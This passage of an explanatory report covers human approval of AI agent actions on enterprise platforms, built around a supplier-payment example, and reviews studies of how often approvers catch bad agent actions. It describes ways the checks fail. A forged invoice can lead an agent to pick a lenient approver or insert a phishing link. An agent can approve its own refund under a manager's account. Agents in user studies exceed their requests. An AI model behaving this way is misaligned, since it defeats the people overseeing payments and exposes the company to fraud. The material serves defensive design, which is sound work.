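- **Sequential:** each approver gets the request only after the previous one has answered.
- **Custom responses:** the maker writes the options and waits for one answer or all of them.

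The manual stages of a multistage approval offer only two approval types, "First to respond" and "Everyone must approve". Microsoft's *Describe Power Automate use cases for approvals* recommends "First to respond" for urgent decisions and "Everyone must approve" when the company needs unanimity.

A request that "everyone" must approve can need fewer people than the maker expects. If the maker assigns it to two groups, Microsoft requires an answer from at least one person in each, so one person can answer for a treasury group of ten. Microsoft also removes from the list of approvers any guest who hasn't accepted the invitation to join the company's directory. If a payment needs approval from the finance manager and an outside accountant who hasn't accepted, the manager's approval alone would presumably release it. If all the approvers are guests with pending invitations, the request fails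 with an error, which is safer than going ahead with an approver missing.

Microsoft warns makers not to assign the same person to more than one stage of a multistage approval, because the flow then fails. A maker can easily do this by accident when the flow looks up its approvers. If the first stage goes to the clerk's manager and the second to the finance manager, the flow works for most clerks but fails for those who report directly to the finance manager. The flow should check for this beforehand and choose someone else for the second stage rather than skip it, which would leave those clerks' payments with only one check.

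Copilot Studio has a setting for assigning reviewers to computer-use agents, but according to a note in Microsoft's documentation, only the maker of the computer-use tool receives the review requests. If the tool uses the end user's credentials, the requests go to the person who set up the connection, and only if that person is also on the list of reviewers. A company that enters its treasury department's address in this setting should test whether treasury gets the emails.

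AWS leaves the choice of approver to the customer's application, and the approver is usually the application's user. A company that has separate reviewers answer through Step Functions needs its own list of who may approve what. AWS recommends stricter approval for financial transactions, which could mean several reviewers or an answer through a separate channel.

ServiceNow checks slightly more. For a supervised agent, it tells the maker to choose a support user who meets the agent's security criteria or, if the agent runs as whoever invoked it, one who has the roles needed to run it. This establishes that the person may use the agent, but not that they may authorize a particular action, such as restarting the payroll database.

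ServiceNow's approval rules are more flexible because they can take the approver from a field on a record. In one ServiceNow example, the request goes to the manager of the person assigned to an incident. A maker can also allow manual approvers, which lets someone add an expert to a pending request. This is sensible for unusual cases, but under the "Anyone approves" rule, each person added can release the action alone. The agent shouldn't have permission to edit the list of approvers.

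In Creatio, the maker must choose whether the requester or someone else approves. With self-confirmation, the person chatting with the agent answers, and the request goes to a designated approver only if that person doesn't answer in time. This is convenient for routine changes. Creatio's other option, delegated approval, is better for payments, because with self-confirmation an independent person would see the request only if the clerk who made it didn't answer.

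### How much a second approver adds

Suppose that each approver catches a bad payment 60% of the time and that two approvers' mistakes are independent. (The 60% is only an assumption for the arithmetic.) The chance that a bad payment gets through depends heavily on the rule:

| Rule for two approvers | Calculation | Bad payments that pass |
|---|---|---|
| First to respond | 0.4 | 40% |
| Everyone must approve | 0.4 × 0.4 | 16% |
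| Both respond, one approval is enough | 1 − (0.6 × 0.6) | 64% |

Under "First to respond", only one person's judgment counts, so the second approver makes a quick answer more likely but catches nothing extra. The result could be worse than 40%, because the person who answers first may be the one who checks least.

The last rule is worse than a single approver, because a bad payment passes if either person misses it. ServiceNow offers this rule as "All responded and anyone approves". With five approvers, a bad payment would pass 92% of the time unless the maker added a rule for rejections. For ServiceNow's older workflows, the company's *Approval* documentation warns that one approval is enough under "Anyone to approve", even if others reject. A sample script in the same documentation approves a request once more than 49% of the approvers agree, so one approval and one rejection would count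 as approved.

The drop from 40% to 16% also depends on the second approver doing a real check. If the finance manager sees that treasury has approved the payment, they may approve it on trust. Let *t* be the share of requests where the second approver does this. The chance that a bad payment passes is then:

```
0.4 × (t + (1 − t) × 0.4)

t = 0       16%
t = 0.5     28%
t = 0.75    34%
t = 1       40%
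```

The second approval loses half its benefit if the finance manager trusts treasury's decision half the time instead of checking the request, and it only adds a delay if they never check.

The first approver may also check less carefully, knowing that someone else will look. If each of the two catches only 35% of bad payments because they rely on each other, about 42% (0.65 × 0.65) get through. A single approver who catches 60% would let through slightly fewer, 40%.

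Two careful people can also miss the same things because they see the same information. Suppose that 30% of bad payments look completely normal in the approval request, so no approver catches them. An approver who catches 60% of all bad payments is then catching about 86% of the rest. Adding a second such approver lowers the share of bad payments that pass only from 40% to about 31%, nearly all of them payments that look normal.

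The second approver should therefore use a different source of information from the first. For example, treasury can phone the supplier, and the budget owner can confirm that someone ordered the goods. Sending both requests at the same time may also help, because in a sequential approval the second person knows that the first has answered. In the earlier payment flow, the finance manager gets the request only after treasury has confirmed the account. That order is reasonable if the manager is judging the purchase, but it makes the manager a poor second check on the account.

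Requiring unanimous approval also stops more legitimate payments. If each approver wrongly rejects 5% of them, two approvers together reject almost 10%. That rate is probably acceptable for payments to new accounts, but it would be a nuisance on every invoice.

### Delegation and reassignment

The platforms let other people answer for approvers who are on vacation. In ServiceNow, an employee opens their profile, picks an active user as a delegate and sets start and end dates. ServiceNow's *Delegate approvals and tasks to another user* says that nobody needs a special role to delegate their approvals, but a delegate who answers through the Service Portal needs one of two approver roles. If the employee ticks "Approvals" but not "All notifications", the delegate doesn't receive the approvals.

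Delegation can undo a careful choice of approver. If the finance manager delegates to a senior clerk for a week, the clerk might be able to approve payments they requested themselves. In Oracle's *Delegate Approvals for Others*, a checkbox determines whether the delegate may approve their own transactions, and it should stay unticked for payments. If a company's platform has no such setting, the company has to build the restriction into the workflow.

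Reassignment moves a single pending request to someone else. BrightWork's *Approvals in Microsoft Teams* describes a "Reassign" button in the Teams Approvals app and a way for the submitter to cancel a pending request. The maker can turn reassignment on or off, at least for text approvals.

A flow can also reassign a request when the approver can't. Devaney's *Reassign An Approval In Power Automate* gives the example of an insurance employee who asks to work from home just before their manager goes on vacation. The standard approval actions don't include reassignment, so Devaney's flow sends a request to the Teams approvals API. Such a flow is useful for an administrator, but an agent shouldn't have it as a tool, because a forged invoice might lead the agent to send a payment request to a more lenient approver.

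According to Salesforce's *Review Approval Work Item Action*, the people who can answer a request without anyone reassigning it include the assignee's delegate, members of an assigned group or queue, and people with a higher role than the assignee. At the furniture shop, a director could therefore answer a refund request when the refunds manager is away. But the same rule might let the director approve a refund that they requested themselves.

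### When the wrong person can say yes

Most of these failures come from confusing a permission with authority. A permission is what an account can technically do, such as sending a payment. Authority is what the company allows a person to decide, such as spending up to $10,000. The platforms manage permissions in detail but usually leave it to the maker to define authority.

Zuora, which sells billing software, links approval rights to editing rights more closely than most vendors do. Zuora's *Limit Supervised mode to specific roles* explains that users can approve an AI's changes only if their own role allows them to make changes. Someone with read-only access therefore can't use the AI to make edits. This rule doesn't provide an independent check, though, because the same user can both propose and approve a change. A clerk may also have permission to edit supplier records but lack the authority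 to accept a new bank account.

A bigger gap appears when the agent has more permissions than the people who use it. In an agent flow, the payment step might use a connection that belongs to the maker. If the maker is a finance administrator, anyone who can start the flow can use the administrator's access. ServiceNow's AI users create the same gap, as with the intern whose agent could restart servers. If the person who starts such an agent is also the approver, they can approve an action that they couldn't perform themselves.

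It can be right to let people approve actions they don't have permission to perform themselves. For example, a finance manager may have the authority to approve a payment but no login at the bank, which is safer. The company does need a separate record of that authority, because the manager's permissions don't show it.

An agent can also inherit too much access from a powerful user. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* describes role filtering, which limits an agent to the roles its builder has permitted, even when an administrator starts it. The filter has no effect on agents that run as an AI user, so the company has to keep that account's roles to a minimum. Both measures limit the damage from a bad approval, but neither determines who is a suitable approver.

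Letting the agent fill in the approver's address is a more obvious mistake. If a maker creates a flow input called "approver" and keeps Copilot Studio's default setting, the model chooses the approver. An attacker could then write in a forged invoice that a certain person in purchasing handles all approvals for this supplier. Microsoft's directory probably keeps out a stranger's address, but it would accept the clerk or one of the clerk's colleagues. An application that emails a link has no such protection unless its developer adds it. The flow should look up the approver in a table that the agent can't edit.

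The requester's name needs the same care. Microsoft's *Standard approvals* lists an input for the requester's email address, which could be wrong if the model fills it in. Microsoft always shows the flow's creator in the approval details to stop people from faking the sender. In an agent flow, however, the creator is the person who built the flow, who may not be the requester. A finance manager who sees a trusted colleague's name there might assume that the colleague wanted the payment, when a clerk asked for it.

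Checking the approver again after the answer covers most of these cases. A Power Automate approval returns the responder's ID, name and email address, so the flow can test who actually answered instead of relying on who should have. For the supplier payment, the condition before the payment could be:

```
If the outcome is Approved
   and the responder is on finance's list of payment approvers
   and the responder's limit is at least 7200
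   and the responder did not request the payment
   and the responder did not change the supplier's account:
       check the account again, then pay
```

The list and the limits should come from the finance system. With two approvers, the flow has to check both responses and confirm that they came from different people. The same condition works after a reassignment or a group response, as long as the approval record shows who responded. The last test is easy to forget. An employee who changes a supplier's bank account and later approves the payment as a manager has controlled both steps that a fraud needs, even if someone else requested the payment.

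### Proving who answered

These tests are only as reliable as the platform's method of identifying who responded. Usually, the manager signs in to Teams or the approval application, and the software records the decision under that account. This proves that someone used the manager's account, though it could have been someone with a stolen password or access to an unlocked laptop. It is still much stronger proof of identity than the email-based alternatives.

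Clicking a plain link in an email proves only that someone had the link. The AWS tutorial discussed earlier has this weakness, and links that work only once don't fully solve it. Kehoe's *Using callback URLs for approval emails with AWS Step Functions* uses such links, but the name in the confirmation email comes from the data that started the workflow. If that data contains the name "Ben", the email names Ben no matter who clicked. An agent that started the workflow and supplied the name would in effect choose who appears to have approved.

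Forwarding can expose the same problem in a product that looks more secure. In *Flow Outlook Approvals*, Burdes (2018) reported that when an approver forwarded one of Microsoft's older approval emails, the recipient could use the email's buttons to approve the item. Burdes added a step to look up the current user, but it returned Burdes's own profile even when a colleague had clicked. SharePoint, where the item was stored, also showed Burdes's name. Burdes eventually switched to Microsoft's newer approvals, which check who responds.

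Microsoft's *Security requirements for actionable messages in Office 365* describes how a service can verify who pressed a button in an Outlook message. Pressing the button sends the service a Microsoft-signed token containing the user's identity. The service should check the signature and confirm that the token was meant for it. It can then compare the user with the expected approver. If the developer leaves out that comparison, a colleague who receives the message as a forward might be able to approve the request, although the token would still identify them.

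Microsoft began retiring those tokens in May 2026 in favor of ones from Entra, its login system. Companies that built their own approval buttons had to update them, because messages that rely on the old tokens stop working. ServiceNow's *Update Outlook Actionable Messages authentication to Microsoft Entra ID* describes the change for its Outlook buttons, which now identify the user by the sign-in name in the new token.

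Approval by email reply depends on the sender's address. A script that a ServiceNow customer posted in *Approval Error Notification* (2017) accepts a reply only from the assigned approver or a delegate whose delegation is current. If another colleague replies to a forwarded request, the script rejects the reply and triggers an error message. When a delegate replies, the script leaves the assigned approver's name in the approver field and adds the delegate's address to the comments, so someone who reads only the approver field would attribute the decision to the wrong person.

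The check also assumes that the company's mail system blocks forged senders. *Using Office 365 for email approvals*, from One Identity, says that One Identity's identity-management software doesn't support approval by reply with Office 365 mailboxes because it can't verify that the sender is on the list of approvers.

When an approval application answers on the reviewer's behalf, as in AWS's recommended design, only the application can record who decided. AWS therefore tells customers to log the reviewer's identity in the application, along with the call that resumes the workflow. Anyone who takes over the application could approve any pending payment under any name, so the application needs at least as much protection as the payment system.

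The agent also must not be able to use the approver's login. Salesforce lets a program approve or reject a request by sending the decision with an access token. If an agent works under the refunds manager's account and can use that action, it could propose a refund and then approve it, and the record might show an ordinary approval by the manager. Giving the agent its own account with no approval rights prevents this. For large payments, the approval application can also require the manager to sign in again with a second factor that the agent doesn't have, such as a security key.

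## What the approver is shown

Even the right approver can release a fraudulent payment if the request leaves out the fact that gives it away. Suppose the company has no treasury step, and the finance manager is the only person who reviews the $7,200 invoice. The manager might get this request:

```
Pay supplier invoice

Payee     Northfield Packaging
Amount    $7,200.00
```

Or they might get this one:

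```
New bank account: pay Northfield Packaging $7,200.00?

Invoice            INV-7731, matches its purchase order
Pay to             account ending 4471
Account changed    December 2, two days before this request
Previous account   ending 0936, used for the last 31 payments
Phone check        none on record
```

The short request would look the same if the supplier had never changed banks, so even a careful manager could not detect the change from it. The longer request gives the manager a reason to phone the supplier before approving.

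In the previous section's example, 40% of bad payments got past one approver and about 31% got past two, mostly because 30% looked normal in the request. If better requests exposed the problem in half of that 30%, and the approver caught those payments at the same rate as other visibly bad ones, one approver would let through about 27%. The percentages are invented, but the example suggests that a company should improve the request before adding another approver.

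### What each platform sends

The line about the bank account appears only if someone builds it in. The platforms supply these parts:

| Request | What it contains | Who or what supplies the important part |
|---|---|---|
| Power Automate approval | Title, details, link to an item, attachments, requester, flow's creator | The maker |
| Bedrock return of control | Name of the action, parameters, invocation ID | The model, though the application decides what to display |
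| Copilot Studio computer-use email | Agent, tool, link to the activity log, deadline, "Requested by", a question, reply box | The model |
| ServiceNow activity panel | Progress messages, questions, earlier answers, name of the supervisor | The agent and its builder |
| ServiceNow approval record | A written reason and the record that needs approval | Whoever filled in the record, possibly an agent |

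In Power Automate, the maker writes the details by combining fixed text with values from the flow. Microsoft's *Create and test an approval workflow with Power Automate* builds a vacation request this way, as one sentence with the employee's name and two dates. The manager doesn't see how many vacation days the employee has left or who else is away, because the maker didn't include either.

With return of control, the customer's application has to build the approval screen from the data Bedrock returns. According to AWS, that data contains a path and a method instead of a function name if the developer defined the agent's actions as a web API. An application that displayed the data unedited might ask the finance manager to approve "POST /payments".

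Microsoft's framework for writing agents in code also leaves the display to the application. In Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals*, the Python sample prints the function's name and arguments, but the C# sample prints only the name. For the supplier payment, the C# version would display "We require approval to execute 'pay_supplier_invoice'", without the amount or the payee. If a developer copied it, the agent would pause correctly, but the approver couldn't make an informed decision.

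Microsoft's *Enabling makers to require human approval for tool calls* (2026) says the planned per-tool switch in Copilot Studio will provide a description of the agent's intended action. That description could be the actual parameters or a summary by the model, so makers should check which it is before relying on it.

The computer-use email has no field for the values the agent is about to submit. For a payment, the amount and account appear only if the model includes them in its question. "Requested by" is also misleading because Microsoft fills it with the maker of the computer-use tool, not the clerk who wants the payment. The reviewer can follow the link to see what the agent has done so far if an administrator has turned on the detailed activity panel. If the payment is on a bank's website, the reviewer should probably check the bank's page before answering.

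ServiceNow's panel displays a message for each finished step of the workflow. The agent's builder can reword these messages, so "Checked server health" only labels the step and doesn't show that the server is healthy. The panel can also list the sources behind an agent's conclusion, such as help articles, but ServiceNow describes this only for finished output, so a supervisor who has to answer a question halfway through may not have the sources yet.

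An approval on a ServiceNow record gives the approver more information, since they can read the record itself. For the payroll restart, the record is the change request, which has whatever fields the company requires.

### Where the text comes from

The text in an approval request can come from the pending call, the company's records or the model, and an approver should trust each source for different things.

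Values copied from the pending call are the best evidence of what the software will do after an approval, as long as it executes that same call. They don't show whether the action is right, because the model chose them and they may repeat a mistake by the requester. In the leave-booking example from AWS, an employee who mistyped a date might notice the error on seeing it again. The finance manager is less able to spot an error, because "account ending 4471" only helps someone who remembers the supplier's account number.

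Showing records from the business system lets the approver check those values. In a sample from Holloran's *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals* (2026), ordinary code looks up the order and puts its total next to the proposed refund. The error is obvious when a request reads "Refund $940.00 of $94.00".

A record shows the approver only what the company's system contains. In a supplier fraud, the fraudster has got someone to change the bank account on record, so a line such as "account matches our records" would be true but give the approver false reassurance. The date of the change is more useful, although it doesn't show who owns the account either. The workflow itself also has to fetch the record, because if the agent looks it up and reports what it found, the approver is reading the model's text instead of the record.

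Text that a model writes can be wrong, and content the agent has read can influence it. Holloran therefore advises against ever relying on the model's explanation of its own action, whereas AWS says reviewers should have the agent's reasoning. An approver can follow both by using the explanation only to look for problems, and not as a reason to approve, however convincing it sounds. For example, the approver would have good reason to reject a refund if the explanation showed that the agent had applied last year's policy.

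An approver can do this only if they know which text the model wrote. ServiceNow helps a little by putting a label under any field that an agentic workflow has changed. Power Automate's details field has no such label, so a maker who inserts an agent's summary there should mark it as the agent's and put it below the facts.

A summary in that field could also contain a web link. Power Automate makes secure links clickable in every client, and its approval emails come from a standard Microsoft account that staff have learned to trust. A forged invoice might get the model to write "verify the new account here", with a link to the fraudster's website. The flow should remove links from any text the model writes.

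According to Microsoft, approvers can read an AI stage's decision and reasons in the history of a completed multistage approval. It isn't clear whether a manager in a later stage sees them while deciding. If the manager needs them, the maker should test this first.

### Making the deciding fact hard to miss

An agent's reasoning, the documents it read and its tool results are usually too long for a notification, so AWS recommends making the stored copy available on the signed-in page where the approver answers. The request itself should highlight the key factors in the decision. For a payment, those would include a new bank account, a first invoice from a supplier or an amount far above usual. Ordinary code can check for each of these, so flagging them doesn't have to depend on the model.

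AWS suggests sending approvers who answer by email a short-lived link to the saved context. This limits the damage if someone forwards the email, but the link may expire before the approver opens it. For example, a manager who is sent a one-hour link on Friday evening can't use it on Monday. A link to a page that loads the context after the approver logs in avoids this.

Lost formatting can also hide the deciding fact. According to Microsoft's *Use Markdown language in Power Automate approval requests*, headings, tables and bold text work in Outlook and on the Power Automate website but not in Teams. The Approvals app in Teams doesn't keep line breaks either, so the separate lines of the longer request above could reach the manager as a single paragraph. The warning is best put in plain words at the start of the title, and the details in short sentences that still make sense when they run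 together.

The "Request for information" step has a similar problem. Microsoft labels its message field "Outlook only", so someone who opens the request elsewhere may not see the message. If treasury has to phone the supplier at an old number, for example, the maker should put that instruction in the title or next to the form field for the number.

Dates can also mislead the approver. Power Automate always displays approval times in UTC, so a request sent from Los Angeles at 5 p.m. on Friday is dated Saturday.

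### What can change during the wait

A manager who approves on Monday is judging facts that the flow collected on Friday. The call or the circumstances may have changed since.

A Copilot Studio hook of the kind Gomez describes could rewrite the call after the approval, and the tool would then receive values the approver never saw. A maker who combines hooks with the per-tool switch should test whether the hook runs before or after the approval.

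Power Automate also has an approval step that lets the approver correct a text draft before approving it. The step returns the accepted text, and the flow has to use that version. For example, if a manager corrects an email to a customer but the maker has connected the next step to the original draft, the customer gets the email without the corrections.

While a request sits in a queue, the circumstances can change even if the call doesn't. Someone may pay the invoice by another route, the supplier may issue a credit note, or the approver may move to another job. Holloran recommends checking permissions again at execution because roles can change in the meantime. Holloran would also require approvers to have permission to perform the action themselves, but spending authority is a better test for a finance manager.

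An approval should therefore cover one exact call, and software should check the facts again before executing it:

1. Before sending the request, save the call with all its parameters, along with the facts that the approver will see, under one request ID.
2. Build the request from this saved copy.
3. When an answer arrives, check that it belongs to this request, that the request is still open and that the approver still has the authority to approve it.
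4. Fetch the facts again and compare them with the saved copy. If an important one has changed, cancel the approval and send a new request.
5. Mark the call as started. If it already has that mark, stop.
6. Execute the saved call.

The maker has to decide in advance which changes matter in step 4. The approval should be void if the bank account has changed or someone has already made the payment. A corrected spelling in the supplier's address shouldn't void it, or the manager will keep getting the same request.

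Step 5 prevents one approval from causing two payments. Holloran lists several ways this can happen, including a double-click, a retry after a timeout and a crash after the payment but before the software saves the result. The step links each action to the ID of its tool call and refuses to execute the same ID again. This won't catch a clerk's second request to pay the same invoice, because each request produces a new ID, so step 4 also has to check whether the invoice is already paid.

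The software marks the call before paying because, in the reverse order, a crash between the two steps could lead to a second payment. With this order, a crash between them leaves the invoice unpaid until someone asks the bank what happened, which is a nuisance but less serious than paying twice.

None of the platforms performs the whole procedure:

| Platform | What it does | What the customer has to add |
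|---|---|---|
| Power Automate | Keeps the flow's values during the wait and returns the answer | Checks of authority and facts, protection against paying twice |
| Bedrock return of control | Matches the application's result to the call by its ID | Everything else |
| AgentCore inline functions | Stores the original call and refuses replayed results | Checks of authority and facts, protection against paying twice |
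| ServiceNow approvals | Hold the flow until the approvers answer | A check that the action is still needed and still safe |
| Salesforce flow approvals | Can lock the record during the wait | Checks of anything outside that record |

The IDs in the Bedrock row don't show whether the application paid the amount that the manager approved. AgentCore refuses replayed results, which protects the agent's conversation, but the application could still have paid the bank twice before it sent a result. In Salesforce, locking a refund request doesn't stop a representative from refunding the same order separately.

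Microsoft's code framework ties each approval to one specific call, because the application creates the approver's answer from the original request object. Bertram points out that Foundry, the Microsoft service that can host such agents, has no built-in approval record, so the customer's own code still has to save what the approver saw.

A hook is the wrong place for step 4, because hooks fail open. In an agent flow, the maker can put the lookup before the payment and let the run fail if the lookup fails.

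### Requests that look open after the answer

By default, Power Automate emails each approval request. Whoever builds the flow can also have it post the request in Teams as a card with buttons. According to Microsoft, if the approver then answers by email or in the approval center, the Teams card doesn't update and still looks as if it needs an answer.

This matters most after a rejection. A manager who rejected the payment by email on Friday and sees an open card on Monday might assume that the answer got lost, or that the clerk has fixed the problem and asked again. Pressing "Approve" on the old card shouldn't affect a flow that has already received an answer, but a company should test this with a harmless request.

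Microsoft's workaround is to turn off the default email, so that the card is the only notification. The manager then has to read the request in Teams, where the formatting is worse. For payments, it is probably better to keep the email and leave out the card, because Power Automate updates the email in modern email clients to show that the request is complete. A plain Teams message with a link to the request can still serve as a reminder, and it has no buttons to go out of date.

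A maker who posts a custom card may also create the request in one step and wait for the answer in a later one. If the manager answers before the flow reaches the waiting step, the flow can get stuck. Microsoft advises keeping the two steps close together.

A request can also stay open after its flow has failed, and it remains in the approval center until the requester or an administrator deletes it. The manager may then approve a payment that no flow will make, and the clerk may believe that the supplier has been paid.

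## How often human approvers catch a bad action

No published study appears to measure how often managers catch bad requests in a company's approval queue. The closest evidence comes from studies of people supervising AI agents, often on programming tasks. They stopped between 14% and 76% of the bad actions they were asked to approve or reject, depending on the study and on what they saw.

### Approval prompts in coding agents

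Coding agents, which write and run software, ask for approval far more often than a payment flow would. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

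Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to measure how often people catch dangerous commands. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) caught the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

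The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in a low figure, because it published the result to explain why an AI check would replace most of the prompts. Still, software developer Simon Willison, commenting on the study, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behavior.

A finance manager might do better than the testers, with real money at stake and fewer requests to read. But the testers had an easier task in one respect, because the command they saw was obviously dangerous, while a $7,200 payment to a regular supplier looks ordinary.

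Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual prompts. They may have rejected some plans because they disliked them, not because they found them dangerous, but the gap suggests that people read more carefully when a request is rare and covers a whole piece of work. Approval requests for payments should probably be rare and cover a whole piece of work too.

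Many users avoid approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that failures in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear (some reports had both). These reports can't show how often users catch bad actions, because people rarely report problems they prevented.

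The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more. They may be watching the agent work instead of approving each step, but a manager who answers approval requests days later can't watch it this way.

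### When reviewing is the whole task

People did better in a study where they had nothing to do but review. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each. Half of the requests broke a restriction that the user had set. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, and the agent tries to send a file built from the raw invoice rows. Each of four groups saw a different display:

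| What reviewers saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Description and exact parameters | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The above, the user's restriction and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

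This is good evidence for putting more facts in the request, but the benefit of rearranging them is less certain. After adjustment, the last group approved 7.9 percentage points fewer bad requests than the third, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, each group approved 7 of 30.

The volunteers judged requests from outside the conversation, much as a finance manager does. However, a manager would rarely see a queue in which half the requests are bad, so they might be less suspicious.

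In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people, none of whom worked in software, supervise an agent working for them through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached, and spent about 142 seconds on the whole day, or 8 seconds per action.

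Some of the seven were fairly harmless. Of the 34 people in that group, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only 12 let it read private messages. The result applies better to users confirming actions on their own tasks than to independent approvers, because the participants knew what they had asked for and a separate approver has to learn that from the approval request.

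Fewer people notice a problem when the agent itself is misleading them. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did tasks with compromised agents. In one task, a note hidden in a resume influenced the agent's advice on whom to hire. With a static disclaimer, 8.6% of participants noticed anything unusual, compared with 20% with a persistent reminder and 25% with an alert that interrupted their work. Technical professionals did slightly worse than other users in all three groups. The study measured whether people noticed a problem, not whether they rejected an action, so its figures aren't comparable with the others. The results suggest that a warning about a new bank account should interrupt the approver, for example by requiring an extra answer before the "Approve" button works.

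### Reviews that wait in a queue

Code review is closer to asynchronous approval because an agent submits a change to a program and a person reviews it later. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of changes written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The changes had not become smaller, and approval rates for changes written by people fell in the same projects over the same period.

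The study attributes this to habituation, meaning that reviewers approved more by reflex. That is plausible, but the figures don't show how many approvals were mistakes, and some reviewers may have learned which changes were safe. Even so, a manager who starts out careful may be much less careful after a few hundred invoices. This is probably the most relevant warning for companies, because it comes from real work in which reviewers answered when they had time.

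*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 12 people returned to finished agent runs and judged whether the answers were right. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions. The sample was tiny, and each display had different tasks. The reasons participants gave for accepting wrong answers are more useful than these percentages. They often said the agent's process looked reasonable. In a later test with 12 people, an improved display helped participants find errors faster but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate. They were also more confident when they missed an error.

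### Older evidence on automation

People relied too much on software long before language models. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit. They responded correctly to 97% of certain events without an automated aid, but to 59% with an aid that failed to flag those events. Approval requests could have the same effect. If the software usually flags new bank accounts, a manager may take a missing flag as proof that the account is old.

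A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many alerts were unimportant, so overriding them was often right. For AI agent approvals, this evidence is mainly a warning about false alarms, since a finance manager reviewing a request lacks the context a doctor has while treating a patient.

Periodic access reviews more closely resemble asynchronous approval of agent actions. A manager receives a list of employees and the systems they can use, then confirms or removes each permission, often days later and with little context. Reliable measurements of how many wrong permissions managers miss are hard to find, so the comparison helps more with recognizing the problem than with estimating its size.

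### Why approving everything looks like good work

Suppose a finance manager receives 200 requests a day and one of them is bad. If the manager approves everything, 99.5% of the decisions are right. Reviewing each request carefully for 90 seconds would take five hours, and on most days nobody could tell from the outcomes whether the manager had done it.

The five hours may still be worth it for the company. If the manager's time costs $80 an hour, a day of review costs $400. If the bad request is a $7,200 fraud and careful review catches 60% of such frauds, review saves $4,320 a day on average. (All these figures are invented.) But the manager loses the five hours, has to answer complaints about late payments, and gets no credit for preventing fraud.

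Careful reviewers can even look worse than those who approve everything. The best group in the Hossain study caught 76% of bad requests but also rejected 14% of good ones. A manager with the same rates would wrongly stop about 28 of the 199 good requests every day and would be right only 86% of the time. After learning how rare bad requests are, the manager would probably reject fewer good ones but also catch fewer bad ones. A company that judges approvers by their overall accuracy or speed therefore rewards them for approving everything.

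### Can human approval keep up?

Burleigh (2026), in *Top ServiceNow exec on clients delivering ‘life-changing’ results with AI agents*, reports that ServiceNow executive Paul Fipps said some clients "can't rely on humans" to keep agents in check. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, so it benefits if companies believe this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem, oversight saturation, in which agents produce more work than people can review and scrutiny may weaken long before a visible failure.

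Markus Nispel, an executive at the networking company Extreme Networks, argues in TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* that approval can become a ritual and that people should review outcomes instead of individual actions. In Nispel's example, an agent repairs a network at 2 a.m. and a person reads a summary of the changes in the morning. This is reasonable when someone can reverse a bad change, but a morning summary comes too late to stop a payment to a fraudster.

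Others argue that a person must authorize certain actions, however capable the agent is. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) describes a design for controlling enterprise agents in which high-value payments and irreversible operations wait until a human authorizes them. This position doesn't depend on a high catch rate, because a company may want a named person to be accountable for each large payment even if that person misses some fraud. The argument is much weaker if that person has one hour to review 200 requests, because they would be accountable for payments they had no time to check.

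*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) puts much of the blame on how companies design agents. Users have to pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time, which a separate approver doesn't have to do. The paper also describes how people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. This affects every approver, because an approval request always shows the agent's choice first. The treasury form described earlier avoids this for at least one fact, the account digits on the invoice, if it doesn't display them.

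AWS takes a middle course by matching the amount of review to the risk. It recommends considering the type of action and also signals from the request, such as its frequency, time of day, origin and any recent anomalies. This is closer to the vendors' position than it looks. Anthropic sells a product that replaces most prompts, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. AWS also sells the tools for its approach, and it gives no measurements of how well they work. Still, the approach is probably the best of these options for payments, because it leaves the manager enough time to check the few payments that matter.

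### Fewer requests

If rules approve 180 of the 200 daily requests, the manager can spend five minutes on each of the remaining 20 and finish in 100 minutes. But any bad request among the 180 goes through, so the rules have to send enough of the bad ones to the manager.

For example, suppose a tired manager who reviews every request catches 20% of the bad ones, and a manager with time to check catches 60%. Rules that send the manager only some requests then catch more overall if they send more than a third of the bad ones, since 60% of a third is 20%. A rule that flags recently changed bank accounts might catch much more than a third of supplier fraud for review, but it would not flag a bill for goods that never arrived.

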